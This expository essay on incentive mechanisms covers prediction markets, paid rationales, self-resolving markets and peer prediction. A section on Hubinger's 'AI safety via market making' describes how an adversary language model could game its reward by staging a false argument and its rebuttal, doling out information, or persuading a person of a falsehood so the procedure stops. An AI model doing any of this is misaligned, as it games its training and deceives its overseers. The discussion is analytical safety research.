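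The 2010 results fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues imagine customers who bought products from one batch. A product breaks in its first month 1% of the time if the factory used good materials and 10% of the time if it used bad ones. For a given quality of materials, whether one customer's product breaks doesn't change the chance that another's will. In a market on the quality of the batch, scored by the log rule, the only equilibrium is for traders to report honestly right away, however often they trade. This result is stronger than the one for the mechanic and the car owner, where honest reports were one equilibrium among many.

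Voters in an election, by contrast, decide separately, and their votes together determine the winner. When traders' signals are independent like these votes, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once. If trading has no fixed end, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information in a finite number of trades.

Whether a trader should report first or wait also depends on the sponsor's choice of scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner consider an event with a prior probability of 90% and two reports that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Under the log score, the first report adds 0.073 to the expected score and the second adds 0.059, so it is better to go first. Under the Brier score, the first adds 0.030 and the second 0.038, so it is better to wait. One contrary report changes a confident forecast only slightly, but two change it a lot, and the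 Brier score puts more relative weight on that larger change. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, finds a similar contrast for signals that follow a normal distribution. The log score rewards traders for reporting honestly and promptly as long as their signals are not too strongly correlated, whereas the Brier score never does when traders can forecast repeatedly.

### The lamp on the stairs

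Suppose a lamp has two switches, one upstairs and one downstairs, and is on when exactly one switch is up, so its state is the exclusive-or of the two. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Alice has seen the upstairs switch, and Bob has seen the downstairs one.

Alice's observation alone leaves the chance that the lamp is on at 50%, and so does Bob's, but the two together determine whether it is on. If Alice first announces that the upstairs switch is up, the forecast stays at 50% and she earns nothing. Bob then combines her observation with his own, moves the forecast to 0% or 100%, whichever is correct, and earns ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If Bob goes first, he earns nothing and Alice earns the 0.69 nats.

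Now suppose both traders have seen the lamp itself. Whoever speaks first moves the forecast from 50% to certainty and earns the 0.69 nats. The other earns nothing, so they will race to speak.

The lamp example also shows why a forecast sometimes needs an explanation. If Alice and Bob can communicate only through the forecast, each honestly reports 50% and neither learns what the other saw. The market closes at 50% even though together they know the answer. Chen and Waggoner's theorems exclude this case by assuming that different information produces different forecasts. A sentence about the upstairs switch would solve the problem, but the trader who supplies it is paid nothing for doing so.

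The result doesn't depend on Alice earning exactly zero. If each switch is up 60% of the time, an honest forecast does reveal what the trader saw. The first trader to forecast earns 0.02 nats and the second earns 0.67, so Alice earns more by waiting until Bob has traded.

### Holding back a premise

An argument often works like the lamp: two premises may change nobody's mind separately but be decisive together. If the sponsor pays each contribution for its marginal improvement, whoever publishes the second premise collects the reward for the whole argument. A contributor who holds only one premise therefore does best to wait until somebody else has published the other. A contributor who holds both has no reason to wait, because she can publish them together and collect the full reward.

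Chen and Waggoner apply their theory to a similar setting, a model of question-and-answer forums by Jain and colleagues (2009). Each participant may post one answer, at a time of their choosing. The asker secretly draws a random threshold and gives the prize to the answer that raises the total value of the posted information above it. A participant's chance of winning is therefore proportional to how much their answer adds to the earlier ones. Participants post immediately when their pieces of information are substitutes, but all wait when they are complements.

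Many people hold a mixture of information they should reveal early and information they should withhold. Suppose that Alice and Bob have both seen that the post has arrived, that each has also seen one switch, and that the market asks about both the post and the lamp. Alice should announce the post before Bob does and keep the switch to herself. Her report is then true but omits the fact Bob needs to predict the lamp. The theory of mixed cases is unfinished, and *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) warns that even a game of four alternating turns could require new methods.

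Ban gives an example in which the expert has no rivals. An unknown quantity x will be announced on Wednesday. Every signal about it is equally likely to be x + ε or x − ε, and nobody knows ε. One signal doesn't reveal x, but two different ones do, since x is their average. The expert gets a signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert publishes on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of knowing x on Monday, before the expert can speak again. If the expert stays silent on Sunday, the expert has a 75% chance of being able to announce x on Tuesday, when the public doesn't yet know it. Under the log score, and almost any other scoring rule, the expert earns more on average by staying silent on Sunday than by publishing an honest forecast.

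Repeated forecasting doesn't always lead experts to withhold information. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, study an expert who gets new information every period about a quantity that the public is also gradually learning. Under the log score, the expert does best by reporting honestly after every new signal. In their model, the public soon observes part of what the expert knows, so withheld information loses value.

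### Repairing the timing

Some signals are complements under every scoring rule, so a sponsor cannot turn them into substitutes by choosing a different rule. Chen and Waggoner show that independent switches like those on the stairs remain complements for every decision problem, even when each is up anywhere from 25% to 75% of the time. *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes* (2018) also proves that signals have this property exactly when they are variants of the exclusive-or.

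Ban considers three changes to the payment instead. One is to pay every participant the score of the final forecast. Alice then gains from mentioning her switch, because Bob's better forecast raises her pay too. But people who know nothing can join and collect the same amount, the sponsor pays more as more people join, and nobody has a reason to hurry. Another is to pay each participant only the lowest of her incremental scores. A further forecast can never raise her pay, so she makes only one forecast, and makes it honestly. She still has to decide when to make it, and she won't report anything she learns afterwards.

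The third change makes late forecasts less rewarding. Chen and colleagues propose shrinking all gains and losses as trading goes on. With two traders who have independent signals, they prove that the forecast then approaches the fully informed one at an exponential rate, though the traders may keep bluffing. Ban weights each forecast's score by when the trader made it, so the old and new scores in a payment carry different weights. A steep enough adjustment restores prompt honesty in almost every setting he examines. It fails when the outcome and one signal together determine the other signal, as happens with x and ε. The lamp has the same property, since anyone who knows that it is on and that one switch is up knows that the other is down. Alice's early remark therefore earns nothing, even with a penalty for lateness.

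### A market for the explanations themselves

Hanson has also proposed buying explanations separately, in response to the complaint that prediction markets don't explain their estimates. A sponsor offers a prize for the best explanation of a market's forecast. Anyone can submit one publicly by posting a bond, and traders bet on which submission will win. At a random moment after the deadline, the mechanism draws two submissions, each with a probability equal to its market price, and an expensive, trusted judge picks the better one. Anyone who submitted earlier than the winner can claim that the winning text is derivative. If a review upholds the claim, the challenger takes the winner's place. Otherwise, the challenger loses the bond.

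The scheme is attractive because the sponsor pays for only one prize and one careful judgement, however many people submit. The bets spread the influence of that judgement over all the submissions. The rule about derivative work also gives people some reason to publish early. If Alice posts her fact about the upstairs switch and Bob then posts the complete argument, she can challenge him. She would win the whole prize if the reviewer sided with her and lose her bond otherwise. Hanson is fairly confident that the scheme would work, but he offers no theorem.

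Traders in this prize bet on the judge's choice, so it rewards the submission the judge will prefer rather than predictive gain. A false explanation can win if the judge can't tell it's false. One reader objected that the scheme would find the most satisfying explanation rather than the most accurate one. A 2025 mechanism avoids the judge by paying experts for rationales according to how much they improve a supervisor's forecast.

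In reply to Hanson, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that the scheme closely resembles a method for training AI systems in which people compare two outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Both need someone who can reliably tell which of two answers is better. Christiano wrote that, in the long run, people will want such mechanisms to answer questions for which no trusted judge exists. Scoring predictions about future outcomes is one possible substitute, but he expected it to bring problems closely analogous to the familiar ones in AI safety.

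## Experts paid for improving a supervisor's forecast

Hanson's prize for explanations depends on a trusted judge, but the mechanism in *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) does not. A supervisor reads what experts write and forecasts an event, and each expert earns the amount by which her report improves his forecast under the log score. The supervisor is the receiver, and the experts are explainers rewarded for predictive gain. The researchers prove that truthful explanation is an equilibrium, but the guarantee is weaker for the explanation than for the probability reported with it.

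### Why a bare probability hides something

Suppose a city wants to know whether a new bridge will open on schedule, and everyone starts at 50%. Two engineers look into it separately, and each reports 80%. The city can't tell from these numbers alone whether the second report adds evidence. It should raise its forecast to 94% if the engineers' evidence is independent, but only to 80% if both read the same soil survey.

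Srinivasan and colleagues model each expert's evidence as small pieces, some of which other experts also hold. They measure evidence in log odds, so separate pieces add up. An expert who gives a rationale, their word for an explanation, reveals the individual pieces and not just the total that a probability conveys, so readers can avoid counting shared pieces twice.

Let ρ be the share of their evidence that any two experts have in common, and let one unit be the distance that a single expert's evidence moves the log odds towards the truth on average. Without rationales, the best a reader can do after t experts is to add up their totals and shrink the sum to allow for overlap. The average shift is then

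t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ).

With an overlap of 0.5, a reader who hears 80% from both engineers counts two thirds of their combined evidence and ends at 86%, which is too high if the engineers read the same survey and too low if they didn't.

With rationales, the reader adds only what is new in each report. A second parameter, α, sets how fast new material runs out. When α is close to 0, every expert after the first adds about the same amount, and when it is 1, each adds a fraction 1 − ρ of what the one before added. The average shift becomes

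1 + (1 − ρ) × [1 − (1 − ρ)^(α(t − 1))] / [1 − (1 − ρ)^α].

With ρ and α both at 0.5, the formulas give:

| Experts | Average shift without rationales (units) | Average shift with rationales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.71 |

If one unit equals 1 in natural log odds, shifts of 1.67 and 2.28 units move a starting forecast of 50% to 84% and 91%. Five experts improve the starting forecast's expected log score by 0.30 nats without rationales and 0.37 nats with them.

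In this model, rationales add nothing if the experts have either no evidence in common or exactly the same evidence, because a reader who knows which case holds can combine the probabilities perfectly without them. A single rationale doesn't help either, because the reader needs two to find where the experts' evidence overlaps. The model also assumes that experts learn nothing from writing a rationale, which many professional writers would dispute.

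### The mechanism, theorem by theorem

The experts arrive one at a time and read all the earlier reports. Each states a probability and decides whether to make the effort of writing a rationale. The supervisor then gives his own forecast to a sponsor. When the outcome comes in, the sponsor pays him the log score of every forecast he made, less the score of the starting forecast. Expert t receives

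aₜ × [ln rₜ(i) − ln rₜ₋₁(i)],

where rₜ is the supervisor's forecast after her report, i is the outcome, and aₜ is her pay in dollars per nat.

The first theorem is that the supervisor reports what he believes, because the log score is strictly proper. The next is that, if the experts are truthful, he copies the latest expert's forecast. She has read everything he has and also knows something he doesn't, so he has no reason to disagree with her.

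Paying experts only for improving a supervisor's forecast removes their reason to explain anything. A bare "80%" moves his forecast exactly as far as "80%" followed by three pages of explanation, so if writing takes any effort, they won't explain. The supervisor nevertheless earns more when they all do, because explanations benefit later experts, who can then combine the earlier evidence without counting it twice. The expert who writes an explanation does the extra work without being paid more for it.

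Srinivasan and colleagues therefore have the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. A bare report then earns nothing, and as long as the sponsor's rate covers the effort, writing pays. Their main theorem says that a truthful perfect Bayesian equilibrium follows. (This is an equilibrium in which everyone also draws conclusions from the reports by Bayes' rule.)

The supervisor will find it hard to keep his commitment to ignore bare numbers. Suppose he is at 50% and a trusted expert writes only "80%". If he ignores her, he gives up an expected 0.19 nats of his pay, and the sponsor loses the information too. If the experts suspect he'll give in, they will go back to bare numbers. A language model may suit the job better, since the sponsor doesn't have to pay it and can program it to ignore bare reports.

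The rate needed to cover the cost of writing also rises with each additional expert. In the example with five experts, the first expects to improve the forecast by 0.20 nats and the fifth by only 0.019. If a rationale takes $20 worth of effort, the sponsor must offer the first expert about $100 per nat and the fifth nearly $1,100.

Even that covers the effort only on average, and in the mechanism an expert decides whether to write after she has seen her evidence. If the fifth expert finds that her evidence would move the forecast from 80% to 82%, she expects about $1.40 for $20 of work, so she does better to say nothing. The theorem's condition on pay uses the average gain, so it is enough only if experts commit to sending a report before they see their evidence. Otherwise the sponsor hears from experts whose evidence would change the forecast a lot and misses the small confirmations, which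 would help later experts see what someone has already checked.

### Strict for the forecast, weak for the reasons

In the truthful equilibrium, an expert lowers her expected pay if she misstates her probability, but she can misstate her reasons without lowering it, as long as they fit the probability.

Suppose the first engineer has cited the soil survey and moved the supervisor to 80%. The second has seen steel delivery records that double the odds, so her honest forecast is 8 to 1, or 89%. She is paid the same whether she cites the records or invents a chat with the contractor that would also double the odds. A third engineer has seen the same delivery records and nothing else. If the second engineer cited them, the third recognises them and leaves the forecast at 89%. If she invented the chat, the third doubles the odds again and the supervisor ends at 94%, which lowers his expected score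 by 0.020 nats but doesn't reduce the second engineer's pay.

In practice, an expert may well gain more from the false rationale. The proof assumes every rationale takes the same effort, but inventing a chat takes a minute and writing up delivery records might take an afternoon. Padding takes even less effort, so a supervisor who checks only that a rationale is present should expect plenty of it.

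Srinivasan and colleagues propose to break the tie by also paying each expert according to the supervisor's later scores. They argue in one sentence, without proof, that only the true rationale lets later experts combine the evidence efficiently, so an expert who gives any other loses money. This gives the second engineer a reason to be honest, because she now bears part of the 0.020-nat loss. But if inventing the chat saves her $5 of effort, her share has to be worth more than $250 per nat to change her mind.

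The repair works only if a later expert holds overlapping evidence and uses it well. For the last expert, or one whose evidence nobody else has, true and false rationales again earn the same reward. If the third engineer routinely overweights delivery records, the second may earn more by withholding them. Ban's objection to paying everyone the final score also applies here, since people with nothing to add would be paid for other people's work.

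*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that pays for evidence separately. It works like Hanson's, except that the rate per nat falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader whose evidence lowers the rate from b₀ to b₁ receives b₁ ln rₜ(i) − b₀ ln rₜ₋₁(i). If her evidence lowers the rate from $100 to $90 and she leaves the forecast at 50%, she gets $6.93 whatever the outcome. If she left it at 90%, she would expect only $3.25, so evidence earns most when the outcome is most uncertain. The researchers prove that when an outside event settles the market, a trader does strictly best by submitting all her evidence.

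That does reward completeness, but the theorem covers only withholding, so a verifier has to check the evidence for fabrication. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a language model as the verifier and letting traders stake money to challenge its rulings. Honesty then depends again on a judge of texts, even though predictive gain was attractive because it didn't need one.

### What the equilibrium takes for granted

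The main theorem requires a supervisor who believes the experts and reasons perfectly. If he discounted their claims by half, as the sceptical car owner did, an expert would earn more by exaggerating, and both the strict guarantee for probabilities and the weak one for reasons would fail. In the equilibrium, the supervisor copies the expert's number. The sponsor could give the expert the same incentive by scoring that number directly, so although she has to submit a rationale, its content doesn't affect her pay.

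Everyone must also share the same starting beliefs and know how much the experts' evidence overlaps. This assumption probably makes rationales look less useful than they are. The reader who combined two reports of 80% into a forecast of 86% knew that the overlap was 0.5, and a reader who has to guess the overlap will do worse with bare numbers.

Srinivasan and colleagues make their most generous assumption when they define a rationale by its effect. Once an expert gives one, later experts know which pieces of evidence it contains, and nobody misreads it or is swayed by its style. Experts may write false or incomplete rationales, but readers throw out any that don't fit the stated probability. To do this, a reader must know what probability each text justifies, for example that delivery records double the odds rather than triple them. A reader who could work this out for every text would hardly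 need the expert's probability.

The set-up also avoids two problems that arise in markets. Each expert reports only once, in a fixed order, so she can't bluff now and profit later. The pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the outcome, which rules out pieces that matter only in combination. Srinivasan and colleagues present no experiments but name them as a natural next step.

### When no outcome arrives

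Some questions never get a clear public answer, such as how much a policy changed wages. For these, Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version that scores experts against the supervisor's own final belief. They adapt it from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. In that earlier design people forecast in turn, and after each report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then stands in for the truth. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q₁ receives

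Σᵢ r(i) ln(q₁(i)/q₀(i)),

the usual payment averaged as if r gave the true probabilities. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.

An early forecaster may gain by lying, because she can influence r. Suppose the forecast is at 50% and she believes 60%. If she says so and the market closes at 60%, she earns 0.02 nats. If she claims 90% and moves the final forecast to 90%, she earns 0.37. The defence is to have enough people with fresh evidence forecast after her that a lie has little effect on the final forecast. For signals that are right 80% of the time, the 2023 bound implies that 21 later signals are enough to keep the final forecast she expects within one percentage point of her honest forecast, whatever signal she claims to have. With enough later signals, honesty is strictly best for her if the others are honest.

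The version with rationales has no such proof. Its designers expect rationales to make lying harder because later experts can correct a misleading one, which seems plausible. But the 2023 argument requires every new expert to bring some minimum amount of new evidence, and in the overlap model that amount shrinks as more experts report. With ρ and α at 0.5, all the experts after the fifth together add only 0.43 units on average, however many there are. If the fifth expert told a lie of one full unit, the later experts would typically not undo it unless one of them could show that it was false.

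The 2024 survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* is more sceptical about ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, and likens them to a bubble with no fundamental value. In the one case it describes, researchers settled a market on scientific replications at its final price because the replications were taking too long. The traders had expected real results to settle it, so the case doesn't test how a market works when traders know it will settle at its own price.

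### Paying an adversary to change a prediction

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training two language models with a person who has to answer a yes-or-no question. One model, the predictor, predicts the probability the person will give to "yes" after reading all the arguments. The other, the adversary, writes a text to move that prediction as far as it can in either direction. The predictor then predicts again, and the loop repeats until the predictions stop changing. Training rewards the predictor for matching the person's final view and the adversary for how far each text moves the prediction. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

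Srinivasan and colleagues reward moving a forecast towards the outcome, or towards the final belief if there is no outcome. Hubinger rewards movement in any direction, so an adversary that takes the estimate from 70% to 40% earns 30 points even if 70% was right. The predictor's foresight is supposed to keep the adversary honest. If a later text would refute an argument, a good predictor already accounts for that and keeps its estimate, so the argument earns nothing. Hubinger also lets each new text draw on questions put to a saved copy of the adversary that wrote an earlier text. Exposing a lie should move the estimate a long way and so earn a large reward.

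The adversary must care only about its current move, which Hubinger calls myopia. An adversary that planned ahead might move the estimate from 70% to 40% with a bad argument, then back to 70% with the rebuttal, and collect 60 points even though the estimate ended where it started. Under a market scoring rule, the scores for the two moves would cancel out. Such an adversary might also release information in tiny portions. Hubinger does not consider the need for myopia a major drawback, because other proposals for training safe AI also need some form of it, and a one-step version should be easier to check.

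One commenter described a case in which the adversary still gains by withholding information. A person has to estimate how many of a large number of coins landed heads, sees only the coins that the adversary reveals, and counts each hidden coin as half a head. If the predictor has already learned to give the right total, the adversary can't move it and gets no reward. But if the adversary habitually reveals one random coin at a time, each text moves the estimate by about half a head, so the adversary always gets some reward. Hubinger replied that such an adversary is exploiting its effect on what the predictor learned earlier, which true myopia rules out. They did not settle how to train a model to be myopic in that sense.

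In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) had open-weight models play the two parts, without the training step. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, also without training. Each of 16 models played both predictor and adversary for up to ten rounds, with no human involved, and the researchers compared the predictor's first and last answers. On questions that invite common misconceptions, average accuracy rose by 6.1 percentage points for the Qwen models, 5.0 for Llama and 2.7 for OpenAI's. On questions about justice, it rose by 10.0 points for Qwen and fell by about one for the other two families. Arguments evidently help some models improve their answers. But the researchers didn't reward the adversary for success, and they assumed good faith and didn't test deceptive arguments, so the trial can't show what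 an adversary would learn to write.

### If the final belief is wrong

Suppose the true probability is 20%, the forecast is at 50%, and there is a false argument that readers never see through. Anyone who reads it ends at 80%, whatever else they read. An expert can make the false argument or the true one, which moves the reader to 20% until somebody brings up the false one.

| Basis of the reward | False argument | True argument |
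|---|---|---|
| The outcome | −0.64 nats | 0.19 nats |
| The supervisor's final belief | 0.19 nats | −0.64 nats |
| Movement in a prediction of the final belief | 30 points | 0 points |

Scoring against the final belief exactly reverses the rewards. In Hubinger's scheme, the true argument earns nothing if the predictor has learned that readers will return to 80% anyway. Once the predictor has also learned to start at 80%, the false argument earns nothing either, and training ends with a stable wrong answer. Hubinger acknowledges that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every counterargument. Another commenter raised a worse possibility: the adversary's first text could persuade the person of something false and to read no further. The estimates would then stop changing, which is the procedure's condition for finishing.

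The self-resolving version gives a positive reward for the true argument if later experts expose the false one, because the final belief then moves towards 20%. But an expert has to decide whether to make the true argument before she knows whether later experts will expose the false one. If she expects them to be fooled, she expects to earn more by repeating the falsehood.

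## Peer prediction: paying for reports when no outcome can be checked

In peer prediction, a payer asks several people the same question and pays each person according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. The method needs neither a supervisor nor an observed outcome, so it suits questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as how good a student's essay is or whether a scientist has ever dropped inconvenient data. Economists call the problem of getting answers to such questions "information elicitation without verification."

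Peer prediction takes its name from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005). The paper gives several reasons why a payer may have no usable outcome. There may be no fact beyond people's opinions, or only the people reporting may know the fact, such as how often their own appliances break down. The outcome may also come too late to motivate anyone, or the report may decide it. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make her negative verdict come true.

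### Turning a report into a forecast

Paying people simply for agreeing discourages them from reporting unusual experiences. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so she will report "good" if she is paid only for matching the next report.

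Their solution converts her report into a forecast. The payer knows from past ratings how often each kind of experience occurs, and uses her report to calculate the probability that another rater, her peer, will say "good". She then receives the log score of that forecast. If she reports a bad experience, the forecast is 54%, which matches her own belief. If she reports a good one, it is 71%. Her expected score is −0.69 nats if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she lies.

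This works because the log score is strictly proper. If the peer is honest, and different experiences imply different forecasts of his report, telling the truth is strictly her best reply. A formula replaces the supervisor used in the previous section's mechanisms, and the peer's report replaces the outcome. Style can't affect the formula's result, but the formula works only with answers from a fixed list.

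Suppose a blender is equally likely to be good or bad, and each rater forms the right impression 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters' impressions agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The payer therefore treats each rater's report, "good" or "bad", as a 68% forecast that the peer will give the same report.

If everyone is truthful, each rater expects

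0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.627 nats.

If she alone reports the opposite of what she found, she expects

0.32 ln 0.68 + 0.68 ln 0.32 = −0.898 nats.

Without her report, the forecast would be 50%, which scores −0.693. Her predictive gain is therefore 0.066 nats if she tells the truth and −0.205 if she lies.

The payments can also compensate raters for effort. A rater who says "good" without trying the blender expects −0.763 nats when the others are honest, so trying it is worth 0.136 nats to her. If she values the effort of trying it at $2, the payer has to offer at least about $15 per nat. Miller and colleagues prove that a high enough rate always exists if the other raters make the effort and report honestly.

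### When everyone says "good"

Suppose that every rater says "good" every time. The forecast always gives 68% to what the peer says, so each rater earns ln 0.68 = −0.386 nats. Her predictive gain is 0.307, more than four times what she gets when everyone is truthful. A rater who says "bad" instead earns only −1.139. Everyone saying "good" is therefore an equilibrium, and raters can do it without trying the blender.

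Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports no longer depend on what anyone observed. The car mechanic's babbling was also one, but it earned her nothing, because the inspection went ahead whatever she wrote. Raters who agree to say "good", however, produce the outcomes that their forecasts are scored on.

Raters can also share a private code without lowering their expected score. If they all call a good blender "bad" and a bad one "good", each expects −0.627 nats, the same as if they all told the truth.

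Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious. A payer can also fund each rater's reward by charging another rater. The rewards then add up to zero, so the raters can't all earn more by colluding, although colluding would still save them the effort of trying the blender.

### Paying for agreement that is surprising

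Later mechanisms try to separate agreement that comes from observing the same thing from agreement that would have happened anyway. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does this by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and how common will each answer be? Each answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted earn a positive score. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

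People who answer truthfully can expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts, because they treat their experience as evidence about everyone else's. A rater who liked the blender predicts that 68% of the others will say "good", while one who disliked it predicts 32%. If the blender is good, about 80% of a large group will say "good", but the average prediction is only 58%. "Good" then scores 0.31 and "bad" scores −0.62. A rater who liked the blender thinks it is 80% likely to be good, so she expects to score about 0.13 if she says "good" and −0.43 if she says "bad".

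The payer needs no past ratings to do this. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the ratio is 1 and the answer scores zero. Truthful raters can't predict the shares exactly, and the payment for predictions penalizes their error, which reduces the advantage of telling the truth. In the blender example, the two payments cancel if they have equal weight, so the payer has to give predictions less weight than answers. Prelec's guarantee also requires an infinitely large group, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, though some variants work with three people.

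Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh took a different approach in 2013, which needs only the answers but requires each person to rate several items. Suppose two raters have both tried one blender, and each has also tried others that the other rater hasn't. The payer gives them a point for agreeing about the shared blender, then subtracts the rate at which their ratings of *different* blenders agree. In the version that later researchers extended to more than two answers, the payment is

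1[same answer on the shared item] − Σₛ F₁(s)F₂(s),

where F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of the answer s in each rater's other reports. Truthful raters expect 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points. Two raters who always say "good" agree about the shared blender, but they agree just as often about different blenders, so they get 1 − 1 = 0.

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck generalized these ideas in 2019. Their framework pays raters according to the mutual information between their reports, which measures how much knowing one report helps you predict the other. Any such measure must be zero when the reports are independent and never increase when a rater garbles her report. Garbling means replacing what she saw with something computed from it, perhaps partly at random, which includes lying, being vague and ignoring the blender.

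Shannon's mutual information, the best-known measure, is the expected predictive gain under the log score. A rater paid by this measure can't earn more by garbling her answers, but some lies don't lower her pay. When both blender raters tell the truth, the mutual information is 0.066 nats. It falls to 0.042 if one of them picks her answer at random a fifth of the time, and to zero if she always says "good". If she consistently swaps "good" and "bad", it stays at 0.066, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it.

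### How many shared ratings the payer needs

A payer has to estimate the mutual information from a limited number of ratings. The guarantee still holds if the average payment equals the mutual information exactly, but no formula achieves this for Shannon's measure with a fixed number of shared items. Kong found a measure for which it is possible. For yes-or-no questions, it uses the square of the determinant of the table showing how often each pair of answers occurs. The determinant is the product of the two agreement rates minus the product of the two disagreement rates, which in the blender example is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. It is zero whenever either rater ignores the blender.

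Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, work out the minimum number of shared items needed. With three or fewer, the only measure a payer can estimate without bias always equals zero. With four or five items and two possible answers, the only such measures are Kong's and rescaled versions of it. Other measures become available at six items.

They also show that every proper scoring rule defines a mutual information, which measures how much one rater's report improves the forecast of the other's. None of these measures can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of items. But if the number can vary from case to case, the measure from the quadratic score can be estimated without bias from fewer than three items on average. A payer could realistically ask two people to rate this few items, such as four blenders. An unbiased payment can still be very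 noisy, however, so a careful rater may easily earn less than a careless one on any particular set.

### Do people tell the truth?

Survey evidence is fairly encouraging. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could catch false claims. The serum's scores heavily penalised claims to recognise these items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. In a 2012 study by Leslie John and colleagues, psychologists answered an anonymous survey about questionable research practices. The truth serum group admitted to more of them than the control group did. Nobody could verify the admissions, but it seems unlikely that many people would invent them.

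A game designed to test whether people coordinate gave much worse results. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 1,988 of whom played a total of 861 games. The players took the role of children who had all visited the same house on Halloween. The house gave out M&M's and gummy bears, and the share of M&M's was equally likely to be 20% or 70%. Each player received one sweet in private, then claimed to a clown that it was one kind or the other. The clown paid the players by comparing their claims, using a generalisation of the method of Miller and colleagues.

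In the first version, each game had three players and 20 rounds. Truthful play was an equilibrium worth $0.91 a round to each player, but each got $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. The share of games in which everyone did so rose from 8% to about 46%, while players settled on telling the truth in at most about 5%. In the second version, agreeing on either sweet paid $1.50, and players in 36% of games settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common overall.

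The researchers then tested two payment rules meant to make coordination less attractive, using groups of four. One removed the equilibria in which everyone makes the same claim. The other cut the pay for unanimous claims to $0.15, compared with an expected $0.50 for truthful play. Both rules largely stopped players from coordinating on a single claim, but no game settled on truthful play. Under the first rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to random guessing.

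Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Peer prediction payments apparently made people less honest than flat pay did.

That conclusion probably doesn't extend to every use of peer prediction. Players stayed with the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims, which made it easy to learn to coordinate. The instructions presented false claims as perfectly acceptable. Telling the truth took no effort, so it didn't matter that flat pay doesn't reward effort. The people on flat pay also played alone, so the groups differed in more than how they were paid. Someone who fills in a survey once has much less chance to learn what others are saying, but a website that pays the same reviewers every week is more like the game.

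### The colour of the box

Multi-task mechanisms and mechanisms based on mutual information both stop raters from profiting by always saying "good". Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown object that both assume each rater has only one thing to report about each item. Students grading an essay can also see its length at a glance, so their reports could agree because they graded on length instead of quality.

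Suppose that half the blenders come in green boxes and half in white ones, regardless of quality. Raters could say "good" for green and "bad" for white. They would then agree every time on a shared blender and only half the time on different ones, which to the mechanism looks like excellent evidence that they are observing something real. This is what each rater expects under three of the schemes:

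| What the raters do | Log score of the peer forecast (nats) | Agreement less chance agreement (points) | Shannon mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tell the truth | −0.627 | 0.18 | 0.066 |
| One always lies, the others don't (the liar's pay) | −0.898 | −0.18 | 0.066 |
| All swap "good" and "bad" | −0.627 | 0.18 | 0.066 |
| All say "good" | −0.386 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| All report the colour of the box | −0.386 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

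The mutual-information payment for the colour is more than ten times the payment for the truth. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the problem is general. For any mechanism that pays only by comparing reports, without advance knowledge of how the raters' observations are related, there is some setting in which everyone does better by reporting an irrelevant signal that takes little effort to observe than by doing the work. This is because comparing reports does not reveal which of the two signals the raters used.

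They recommend checking a few answers. With some probability, a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, examines the item, and the rater's pay depends on whether she agrees with the evaluator. Otherwise, she gets a flat fee. Her pay no longer depends on the other raters, so if checks are frequent enough, she does best by making an effort and reporting honestly, whatever the others do.

The researchers prove that combining checks with peer prediction increases the number of checks needed, for every mechanism of this type that they know of. Suppose a point in the table's third column is worth $10, trying a blender costs a rater 30 cents of effort, and the evaluator is always right. On a checked blender, an honest rater expects to earn (0.8 − 0.5) × $10 = $3, while one who reports the colour expects to earn nothing. If raters get a flat fee for unchecked blenders, checking just over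 10% of all blenders is enough to make honest work worth the effort.

With peer prediction on the unchecked blenders, reporting the colour earns $5 each time and telling the truth earns only $1.80. The payer must now check at least 56% of the blenders for the raters to be better off all telling the truth than all reporting the colour. Raising the stakes tenfold reduces the earlier minimum to 1% but this one only to 52%, because it also increases what raters earn by coordinating on the colour.

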